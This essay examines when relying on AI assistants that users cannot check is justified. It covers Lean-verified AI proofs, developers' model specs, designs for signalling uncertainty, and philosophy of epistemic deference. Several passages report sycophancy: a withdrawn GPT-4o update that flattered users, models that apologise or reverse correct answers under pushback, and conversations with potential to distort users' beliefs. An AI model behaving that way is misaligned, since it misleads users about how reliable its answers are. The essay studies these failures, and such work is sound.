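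The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with this eye disease, and it excludes people who have had certain eye treatments. A nurse who knows nothing about retinas can check most of those conditions by asking the patient. So a certificate can help people who can't judge the results, as long as it states its limits in terms they can apply. A general assistant has no such limits, since people ask it about anything. A company could build a tool that answers only questions about vehicle deductions for small businesses in one country and one tax year, and a regulator could test it quite thoroughly. It would be less useful than a general assistant, but the shop owner would know what the test result meant.

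She could also pay an accountant to review the answer. At $30 per check, reviewing one answer each for a thousand shop owners would cost $30,000. If they instead split the cost of checking the random sample of 200 returns described earlier, each would pay $6 for a fair estimate of the error rate. But the accountant would correct only the 20 or so mistakes in the sample, leaving about 80 shop owners with a wrong answer.

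The accountant's review is most useful if she reaches her own conclusion before she reads the assistant's. Otherwise automation bias may make her what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector", someone who would agree with the assistant whether or not it was right, and whose agreement adds no evidence. But working independently takes longer, which removes much of the saving that made the assistant attractive.

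### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a proof-checking program can stand in for the user's judgement without depending on sampling or a reviewer's attention. Lean is a formal language for stating theorems and writing proofs, with a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result is the same whoever wrote the proof and however well it reads. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs on such a scale that mathematicians relied heavily on this check.

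One of the most important settled Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, the determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows only as a polynomial in the grid's width n. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

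Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI proofs of the conjecture on 23 November. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c, and that OpenAI's gives the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any polynomial n^k, which equals exp(k log n), so no polynomial number of operations is enough. The best known method takes roughly 2^n operations.

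Anthropic's paper runs to 70 pages, and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. The repository stated at release that no human mathematician had checked the proof, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI's Lean version has some 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean. That proof has 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take almost seven months.

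A proof can pass a formal check even if specialists can barely read it. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, as saying that the proof was impossible to read without AI help. The proof still came with a Lean certificate. The validity of such proofs does not settle whether mathematicians learn anything from them.

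Someone still has to run the check, and most people's computers can't handle the largest proofs. Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the blog Xena to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he writes that his own computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checking program can also have bugs, and Lean has had at least one that could have let a false proof through.

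In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Trusting Lean in this way is epistemic dependence, but Lean, like a calculator, does one narrow job that many people have examined.

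### Whether the theorem is the one announced

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Two short lines of Lean can appear to state this and compile without errors, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

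A mathematician who knows Lean would spot that at once. Other statements are much harder to check because they rest on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed just to state it take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would usually make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. The proof is good evidence against mistakes of that kind, but a mistake can also leave the statement true and weaker than intended.

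Sometimes the formal statement is plainly a different theorem. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and Xena counts about 290 results with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people or programs coding the wrong theorem into it.

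The case of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, shows what it takes to rule this out. OpenAI had an AI proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and submitted it to a committee of five experts under the physicist David Gross. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether the formal proof agreed with the informal one.

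In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explain that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the object in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. If an existence theorem lists too few properties, some other object might also satisfy it. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The proof had been valid all along, but only people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory could tell that the first theorem fell short of the announcement.

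The committee also concluded that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on. Lean does not check citations, so a proof can pass every formal test and still present other people's ideas as new. In September, a dispute over credit had already overshadowed OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

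All this took five senior scientists several weeks and lost them goodwill. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) describes how they held back 1,147 pages of OpenAI's written proof while they checked the Lean version, and how mathematicians pressed them to publish. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, because readers then get the proof with an account of what it establishes. But it accepted that the group doing the checking shouldn't set such a policy for itself, and it released the remaining material, marking each item as unassessed.

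Machine checking would settle less for tax advice than for mathematics, where people agree on what a term like "permanent" means. Suppose a government published its deduction rules as code, and an assistant had to derive each answer from them formally. A checker could confirm that the answer followed from the rules and the facts the shop owner had entered. Somebody would still have to judge whether the code matched the statute, and whether a Saturday drive to a supplier who is also her cousin counts as business use.

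### Trusting a process because it is reliable

Goldman's 1979 theory of justified belief, process reliabilism, also bears on all these substitutes. Under this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to computer simulations in 2018 as computational reliabilism. They argued that people can be justified in trusting a computation that nobody can follow, as long as the process behind it is reliable.

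Durán and Formanek named four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can verify a program's calculations and validate its results against measurements, test whether the results hold when the model changes, review the program's past successes and failures, and draw on experts' knowledge of the subject. In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this to medical AI. They concluded that a doctor can be justified in believing a program's result without seeing how the program reached it, but that acting on the result raises further ethical questions, such as who is responsible for a mistake.

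The theory explains why it is reasonable to trust a calculator, or Lean, but it is harder to apply when it is unclear which process has to be reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used it to argue against reliabilism in 1998. The assistant in the benchmark example is 95% reliable on tax questions and 59% reliable on hard ones, and both figures describe the process that produced the answer about the van. A reliabilist can reply that she should use the narrowest class of questions for which there is enough evidence. This seems sensible, but narrower classes have fewer results, and she would need to know some tax law to tell which class her question belongs in.

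Another objection goes back to Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined a man with perfectly reliable clairvoyance and no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the president is in New York. Most people hesitate to call this belief justified, although it comes from a reliable process. A shop owner who trusts a good assistant without any evidence that it is good is in much the same position.

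Computational reliabilists can answer that they ask for evidence of reliability, which the clairvoyant lacks. But their evidence consists largely of validation studies and experts' assessments, which the shop owner can't evaluate either, so she has to trust the people who ran the tests. That still improves her position, because she can apply Goldman's questions to them and find out who paid for the test, whether they have a professional reputation to lose, and whether their earlier verdicts proved correct.

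A process can also stop being reliable. Naeem and Hauser (2024) argue in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?* that someone relies on a process responsibly only if she is in a position to notice when it goes wrong. They imagine Saira, who is blind and wears a device that names the objects in front of her. After a year she no longer thinks about the device, but she would notice if it failed to name her kitchen table, because she knows the table is there. Another user, Amna, has a device that often misses doors. She still forms reliable beliefs with it, because she has learned to act on what it names and not to infer that there is no door when it doesn't name one.

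Both women can check the device against things they know in other ways. Naeem and Hauser admit that this gets much harder when a device fails rarely or without a visible pattern, and the shop owner has no such knowledge to check her tax advice against. If the law changed in January and the assistant kept applying the old rule, its answers would look the same as before. An accountant who reviewed a fresh sample every month would see the error rate jump and could warn all thousand shop owners before they filed.

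## How assistants are built and instructed to limit dependence

Few shop owners have an accountant who checks their assistant's answers every month, but the assistant's developer can affect every conversation through how it trains the model and designs the product around it. Developers of leading assistants say they want to strengthen people's judgement. This aim is commercially awkward, because features that make people think harder tend to make a product less pleasant to use.

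### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how they want their models to behave. Anthropic trains its model Claude on its document but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the latest version of its document, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Claude’s Constitution*, ask Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, judged by whether she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can just write it. Claude should act differently if she has said she wants to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on Claude is bad for her. They also accept that people can sensibly trust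 an AI they can't check, as they trust a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the AI is reliable and that their trust responds to how reliable it is. The shop owner's trust fails the second condition, because she would trust her assistant just as much if its tax answers got worse.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as a tool for empowering users, and the company wanted to maximise their autonomy as far as this was safe. The revision of 29 October 2026 makes "human agency" one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

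Under a passage of the new Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT, OpenAI's model, should also consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, GPT can point out that she might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Under Anthropic's test, Claude estimates what a person would endorse, while OpenAI puts more weight on letting her reflect for herself. The difference may be small in practice, since Claude can also ask her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do when the values conflict.

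Microsoft published its own draft code of conduct for AI models for public consultation in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document about keeping humans in meaningful control of very powerful AI, which Microsoft intends to use in developing its models from 2027. However, someone can control an AI system and still depend on it, like the shop owner, who can stop her assistant whenever she likes but can't file her taxes without it.

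### The shop owner and the student

The shop owner would probably pass Anthropic's test. She wants a correct tax return and doesn't want to learn tax law, so Claude should answer her question rather than set her exercises. But she would endorse relying on the answer only if it was right, and Claude may not know whether it is. Claude can at least ask for facts she knows, such as which country she lives in and how much of her driving is for work. It can also tell her which year's rules it used and suggest that she call an accountant if a lot of money is at stake. OpenAI's guidance leads to a similar reply. GPT might warn her that she may have to spread the cost of the van over several years, then leave the decision to her.

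A request for a finished essay is a harder case. If a student has told Claude that she wants to write better, a finished essay works against her aim, and Claude should offer to discuss her outline or criticise a draft. If the request gives only a title, Claude has to guess whether the user is a student avoiding homework or, say, a teacher preparing an example for class.

GPT could ask what the essay is for, or remind her that she will have to write the next one in an exam hall, and then write the essay if she still wants it. The new Spec also has guidance on using context such as earlier conversations, which might show that she is taking a writing course. Newsroom America explains that developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within the limits that developers set. A school could therefore offer a tutor that never writes essays, and its pupils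 could not override that restriction.

Microsoft's emphasis on human control does not settle how much of the work the model should do in either case, because both people stay in control whether it does all of the work or none.

### Stating uncertainty

An assistant can tell users when it is likely to be wrong. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a simulated AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

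Suppose an assistant gives a thousand shop owners one tax answer each. It gets 100 answers wrong and expresses doubt about 150, of which 60 are wrong. If only the people who saw a doubtful answer paid an accountant $30 to check it, they would spend $4,500, and a perfect accountant would correct 60 mistakes. Checking 150 answers at random would cost the same but correct only about 15. About 95% of the 850 unchecked answers would be right, compared with 90% under random checking. This benefit depends on the assistant expressing doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Adding "please consult a professional" to every answer would not help people decide which ones to check first.

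Training can discourage assistants from expressing doubt. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models rarely expressed uncertainty even when they were wrong. They traced this partly to human raters in training, who tended to mark down answers that sounded unsure. A developer that wants an assistant to express doubt usefully therefore has to reward accurate confidence separately from raters' approval.

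Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support*, think better displays of uncertainty would help. But they worry that working with AI can weaken people's ability to monitor their own thinking, and they doubt that better displays and user training are enough to protect it. They want designers to plan the AI's role in the whole workplace. For example, an accounting firm could send every doubtful answer to a senior colleague, so that a busy trainee would not have to decide whether 70% confidence was good enough.

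### Sources that users can check

In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources. This is encouraging, but in an earlier experiment retrieved passages made people overconfident.

Sources can help only if people open them and they support the answer. In March 2025, Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that when a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that citations in four AI search engines fully supported only about half of the sentences. Answers that seemed more useful also tended to have less accurate citations. Those products are now old, but readers who never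 open the sources would not notice whether citations had become more accurate.

It would help the shop owner if the assistant quoted the tax rule beside its answer, with the country and tax year, and listed the conditions it had assumed her van met. She still couldn't judge how a court would read the rule, but she could notice that it applied to leased vans and that she had bought hers. A link to a tax office's home page would do little to help her.

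### Asking for the user's own attempt first

In psychology, "cognitive forcing" means making people stop and think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in 2021 with 199 people, who had to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In one version, people chose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

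Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so this approach may do least for those most inclined to accept answers without reading them.

Later evidence is more mixed. In 2022 Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also asked for a colleague's opinion less often when they disagreed with the AI, and they rated its advice as less useful. Committing to an answer can evidently make an expert attached to it. The extra step did not make the task take longer, so lost time does not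 explain the radiologists' lower opinion of the tool.

De Jong and colleagues (2025) tried a gentler version in which people saw only part of the AI's explanation and had to complete the reasoning themselves. They found less overreliance than with full explanations.

Trying a problem first seems to help people learn when a good explanation follows. Kumar and colleagues found in 2023 that people practising mathematics learned more from a language model's explanations than from correct answers alone. The benefit was largest for those who had tried the problem first. But in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, an immediate answer with an explanation worked better than hints. Trying first is probably most useful to someone who knows enough to make a serious attempt. The shop owner could write down a guess about her van, but comparing it with the assistant's answer would not tell her which was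 right.

### Delaying and rationing help

A delay gives people time to form their own view, and a limit makes them save the assistant for problems where they need it. In the chess-club trial, students improved much less when they could reveal the best move at any time, and many kept revealing it even though they knew this would slow their learning. People may therefore find it hard to limit their own use.

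The best limit depends on the person and the problem. In 2024 Buçinca and colleagues used a learning algorithm to choose whether to show people a recommendation, an explanation or nothing for each decision. In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, the versions designed to improve accuracy did so, but those designed to help people learn worked only some of the time. The algorithm can get feedback on accuracy right after each decision, but it gets less feedback on learning, which shows up later.

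Limits are also easy to get around outside the laboratory, where a student who has used up her three hints can open a different assistant in another tab.

### Study modes

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google introduced modes in which the assistant guides a student with questions and hints. They combine several of the measures above by asking for an attempt, delaying the solution and adjusting the help to the student's replies. Google's Guided Learning produced gains in Sierra Leone when teachers built lessons around it.

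That trial doesn't show what happens when a student does homework alone. She can turn off ChatGPT's study mode in the middle of a conversation, so she has to want to learn when she is most tempted to finish early. Students who choose study mode might have worked hard anyway. A fair test would randomly give some students an assistant that starts in study mode and others one that starts in ordinary mode, let both groups switch, and examine everyone without AI some months later. If most students turned study mode off within a week, making it the default would offer little protection.

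### Disempowerment in real conversations

To find out how often assistants harm people's judgement in daily life, which laboratory experiments can't show, Anthropic used a language model to sort about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic looked for three kinds of "disempowerment" (coming to hold less accurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not one's own, and acting against one's own values) and four circumstances that make them more likely, including reliance.

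Each feature had a scale from none to severe. The scale for beliefs ran from Claude giving accurate information with suitable humility, through flattering people's doubtful ideas, to confirming their delusions. On the scale for reliance, asking "should I send this now?" was much less severe than handing over every decision.

| Feature of the conversation | Severe in about |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
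| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User's vulnerability | 1 in 300 |
| Emotional attachment to Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority over oneself | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases were rare, but at 1 in 2,500 conversations, there were still about 600 in this sample. Mild potential for disempowerment was much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

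People rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more highly than usual. Their ratings fell below the usual level when the conversation showed that they had acted on Claude's judgement and regretted it, for instance by sending a message it had drafted. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings. A developer that relied on ratings would therefore miss cases in which users had been misled without noticing.

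The study measured potential rather than actual harm, and the conversations show only what people typed. If the shop owner asks one question and copies a wrong figure from the answer into her tax return, nothing in the conversation will look like dependence. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how many people accept answers they can't judge, and better evidence about people who visibly give up their own judgement, usually over relationships, health or other personal matters.

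### What models do when users disagree

Someone who can't assess an answer may push back to see whether the assistant stands by it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models reply. They wrote 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, then challenged each model's answers with prepared objections ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Another language model classified the 32,340 replies.

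The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. Their tone was far more accommodating. They apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with her in 85.1% of replies, and pushed back openly in only 2.3%. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those kept the original claim, so almost one reply in five apologised for an answer and then repeated it. A user could easily take the apology as a sign that the model had reconsidered.

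Strong objections drew apologies 42.4% of the time, compared with 22.5% for mild objections, although the strong ones contained no better arguments. Only 12.0% of replies cited a named source, which a user would need to settle the disagreement.

Models also differed a great deal, with GPT-5.2 dropping its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. The differences did not follow capability, so Alnasser and colleagues attribute them to developers' choices in training.

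Challenging a model's answer is informative only if the model changes wrong answers more often than right ones. The study can't show whether this happens, because about 96% of the factual answers were right to begin with, so keeping them was usually correct, and advice can't be checked against an answer key in the same way. An older experiment by Laban and colleagues had discouraging results, with models reversing their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?" and their accuracy falling by an average of 17%.

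When asked for advice, the models deferred to someone else in 28.3% of replies, often by recommending a professional. They did this in 57.3% of replies about health, 49.4% about law and 32.7% about finance. The shop owner's question involves both law and finance, so if she objected, her chance of being told to see an adviser might be between a third and a half. She would be told this because of the subject, not because the answer was doubtful, so it would not help her decide which questions are worth $30.

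Each conversation contained only one objection, written from a template, and the researchers tested the models without web search and outside the companies' own chat products. The classifying model agreed with a human in only 70.9% of cases on whether a claim had been kept, softened, dropped or replaced, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. The broad contrast between tone and content is more reliable than the exact shares.

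### Whether limiting help is paternalistic

An adult who asks for an essay has usually decided what she wants, and an assistant that makes her write an outline first puts its developer's view of her interests above her own. Limits can also waste the time of people who don't need them. An accountant who had to spend three minutes writing her own answer to one question on each of 400 tax returns would lose 20 hours.

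OpenAI acknowledges this objection in its new Spec, which warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. In a March 2026 explanation, OpenAI also said that it trains models to follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, because it values autonomy and intellectual freedom.

One reply is that a default leaves people free if they can easily change it. If an assistant offers a hint and a button for the full answer, the accountant loses only a second. But the chess students had such a button too, so a limit that anyone can remove may be too weak for the people it is meant to help. Making it impossible to remove would be paternalistic towards everyone else.

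A better reply is to let people set their own limits in advance. A student could tell her assistant on Sunday not to write her essays until the end of term. If she asked for one on Thursday night, it could refuse, or make her wait a day before lifting the limit. This also fits Anthropic's test, since she would have chosen the limit herself after reflecting on it. It would not help someone who never thinks of setting a limit. Schools also have a separate reason to set limits for their pupils, because they have to know whose work they are marking.

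Most of the objection doesn't apply to telling people about uncertainty and sources, because doing so doesn't take away any of their choices. The shop owner can't make an informed decision about her tax return without knowing that the answer is doubtful.

### Whether developers profit from dependence

Developers earn more when people use their assistants more, and a customer who can't do without an assistant is unlikely to cancel her subscription. Critics can fairly ask why a company would try to make its customers need it less. The experiments on cognitive forcing also suggest that people would prefer a competing assistant that required less effort from them.

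This pressure can work without anybody intending harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to trials with users, which had gone well.

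Developers can reply that they withdrew the update, and that a reputation for misleading people is bad for business. OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" among the goals behind its Spec. Anthropic published its disempowerment figures even though they were unflattering. Schools and employers also pay for assistants, and have reasons to want pupils who can pass exams and staff who can catch mistakes.

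These replies are strongest for harms that people notice, because competition gives developers little reason to fix problems that their customers can't detect. Flattery became a public embarrassment because users could see it and post examples. But if the tax office notices only two of a hundred wrong answers about vans, the assistant's reputation will hardly suffer. Nor will it suffer if trainee accountants learn a little less each year, since nobody can see what they would have learned otherwise.

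Developers could show that they take such harms seriously by testing a design that demands more of users and publishing the results, including how many customers they lose. Large buyers could run their own tests without waiting for these results. Before renewing a contract, a school district or an accounting firm could test a random sample of its people without the assistant, plant mistakes in the assistant's answers to a few others, and count how many they catch.

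## When dependence on AI is ethically acceptable

The shop owner can't wait for such tests, because her tax return is due in a few weeks. It may be reasonable for her to act on the assistant's answer even though she can't judge it, since most of what anyone believes about medicine, law or physics comes from people whose work they couldn't check.

### Why thinking for oneself can be less rational

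In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine tracking down the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and much of it takes years of training to understand.

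He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If an expert has good reasons to believe something, and a layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has them, the layperson is justified in believing it too. This holds even if she could never do the research herself and wouldn't understand the expert's reasons. Otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them would hold a smaller share of the evidence.

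Hardwig thinks that laypeople who try to escape this dependence by reading up on a subject often end up with worse beliefs. A patient who studies her symptoms and diagnoses herself replaces a doctor's judgement with a cruder one. She can raise objections, but only someone with medical training can tell whether they are sound, so she should accept the doctor's verdict on them even if they still seem good to her. Hardwig considers Kant's advice to think for oneself a romantic ideal that nobody could follow on every subject.

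He allows some exceptions. The patient can rationally refuse to defer if she has reason to think the doctor has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to her than to another doctor, who could examine the arguments instead. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend belief or, if she has to act, accept that her choice has no rational basis.

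Hardwig holds that the layperson has evidence only about the expert, not about the matter itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that claim but agrees that experts have to depend on one another. The shop owner doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a good reason to think her adviser is right is a good reason to follow the advice, whether or not it counts as evidence about the matter itself.

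The argument applies less clearly to AI. Hardwig identifies experts by their sustained inquiry into a subject, since laypeople often can't tell whether an expert's views are true. The shop owner can find out that an accountant studied tax law and has practised for ten years. A language model has not investigated tax law in this sense, but it has learned from text by people who have. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that these models reliably transmit information that people have already justified. If so, the assistant adds a link to the chain of reasons, but the chain still ends with someone who has the evidence, as Hardwig requires.

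This description fits most tax advice, but it no longer fits everything that language models produce. When AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, no human had settled the question, so there were no human reasons to pass on. Mathematicians could rely on that result because a proof checker had confirmed it. The shop owner has no such check, so her dependence is reasonable only if she has other evidence that answers like the ones she gets are usually right.

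### Trust and accountability

Hardwig also thought that scientists depend on one another as laypeople depend on scientists. He described a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team went through 2.5 million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number, so each had to trust that the others had worked honestly.

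Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that AI doesn't fit this arrangement. She follows the philosopher Annette Baier in distinguishing trust from reliance. A climber whose rope breaks may be disappointed but isn't betrayed, because only a person can betray someone's trust. Scientists trust their colleagues not to invent data or steal ideas, and to make acceptable decisions about which errors to risk. They also limit the need for trust by using peer review and keeping records that others can check.

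Ordinary instruments cause no difficulty, because somebody built them, understands them and can answer for them. A person who crosses a bridge, for example, trusts its engineers. But many AI systems have what Paul Humphreys called "essential epistemic opacity", meaning that people could never know everything relevant about how they reach a result. Koskinen gives the example of a small printed patch that makes image classifiers identify a toaster whatever else is in the picture. The researchers who designed the patch could not fully explain why it works. Scientists who use such a classifier depend on it much as they would on a colleague, but nobody can take full, informed responsibility for what it does.

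Koskinen answers the objection that human minds are opaque too by arguing that scientists have to justify their claims in public, with reasons that don't depend on what happened in their heads. She accepts that scientists can safely use an opaque program to suggest a hypothesis if they then establish it by other means. A formally checked proof roughly meets this standard, because its validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

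Koskinen seems to set too strict a standard when she ties responsibility to full understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, yet its makers could still answer for its dose, purity and testing. The developer of a tax assistant could likewise answer for how thoroughly it had tested the advice and compensate people for mistakes. Koskinen would still be right about decisions within the system that nobody consciously made, such as how doubtful a deduction has to be before the assistant warns against it. An accountant makes that decision for her client and can defend it. The lack of an accountable adviser is therefore a defect, but one that law and contracts can partly remedy.

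### Authority without beliefs

On the usual view, an epistemic authority knows or understands far more about a subject than the person who defers to her. Language models presumably have no beliefs, and without beliefs they can't know anything. Yet people consult them much as they consult experts. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes three ways to resolve this conflict that the philosopher Rico Hauswald considered: deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority.

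Hauswald changed the definition. On his account, someone defers to a language model when she treats its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to believe what they suggest. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably related to the truth. A source's authority then depends on what it can do for the person consulting it, and it doesn't need a mind.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that if accuracy were enough to make something an authority, a tree's rings would be an authority on its age. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, or that people are obliged to rely on a system because it predicts accurately. Mizrahi argues that a machine that can't take responsibility for its outputs does not deserve the respect owed to an authority.

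Bell's proposal helps to settle much of this. It is to treat an AI system as if it were a human informant, then ask whether any difference between the two matters for the question at hand. If the shop owner wants to know what to believe about her van, she needs to know how often such answers are right, and the assistant's lack of beliefs doesn't affect that. If the answer is wrong and she wants someone to put it right, accountability matters a great deal. Hauswald can therefore be right about belief, and Mizrahi about responsibility. Tree rings may not count as an "authority", but people should still use them to find a tree's age.

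### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Even if the assistant is reliable enough to deserve deference, the shop owner may have a hunch of her own, and philosophers disagree about what she should do with it. In 2012 Linda Zagzebski argued for preemptionism, the view that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons. On this view, if the assistant is right more often than the shop owner, mixing in her own opinion will make her less accurate than copying its answer.

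Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends the "total evidence" view, on which a person should weigh an authority's word together with her other reasons. He thinks the rival view, preemptionism, on which the authority's word replaces those reasons, is especially risky with AI. People may assume that a system with a good record is infallible and has already considered everything they know. The system also gives few signs of hesitation or bias that might make them think again. And if it offers no reasons, someone who sets her own reasons aside has none to replace them.

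The two views can be tested on an invented example. Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of yes-or-no tax questions, a novice on 55% and an accountant on 85%, and that their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, each person would get these results:

| | Novice | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which she disagrees with the assistant | 460 | 220 |
| Assistant right when they disagree | 88% | 61% |
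| Assistant right when they agree | 92% | 98% |

The novice gains nothing from her own opinion. The assistant is right in 88% of their disagreements, so if she weighs the evidence correctly, she will always follow the assistant, as Zagzebski recommends. If she weighs it badly and sides with herself in a fifth of the disagreements, chosen by feel, she will typically turn 81 right answers into wrong ones and 11 wrong answers into right ones, ending up with 830 right answers instead of 900.

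The accountant would also lose by overruling the assistant at random, but she may know when to overrule it. In 85 of the 220 disagreements, she is right and the assistant is wrong. Suppose she recognises that the assistant has used a repealed rule in 40 of these and overrules it, but also overrules it by mistake on five other questions. She then gets 935 questions right. She would lose this advantage if she always deferred to the assistant. Her disagreement is also a useful warning, because the assistant is right 90% of the time overall but only 61% of the time when she disagrees with it.

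Lange doesn't ask people to weigh every answer from scratch. He thinks they should defer by default, and withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area for which the system has been validated.
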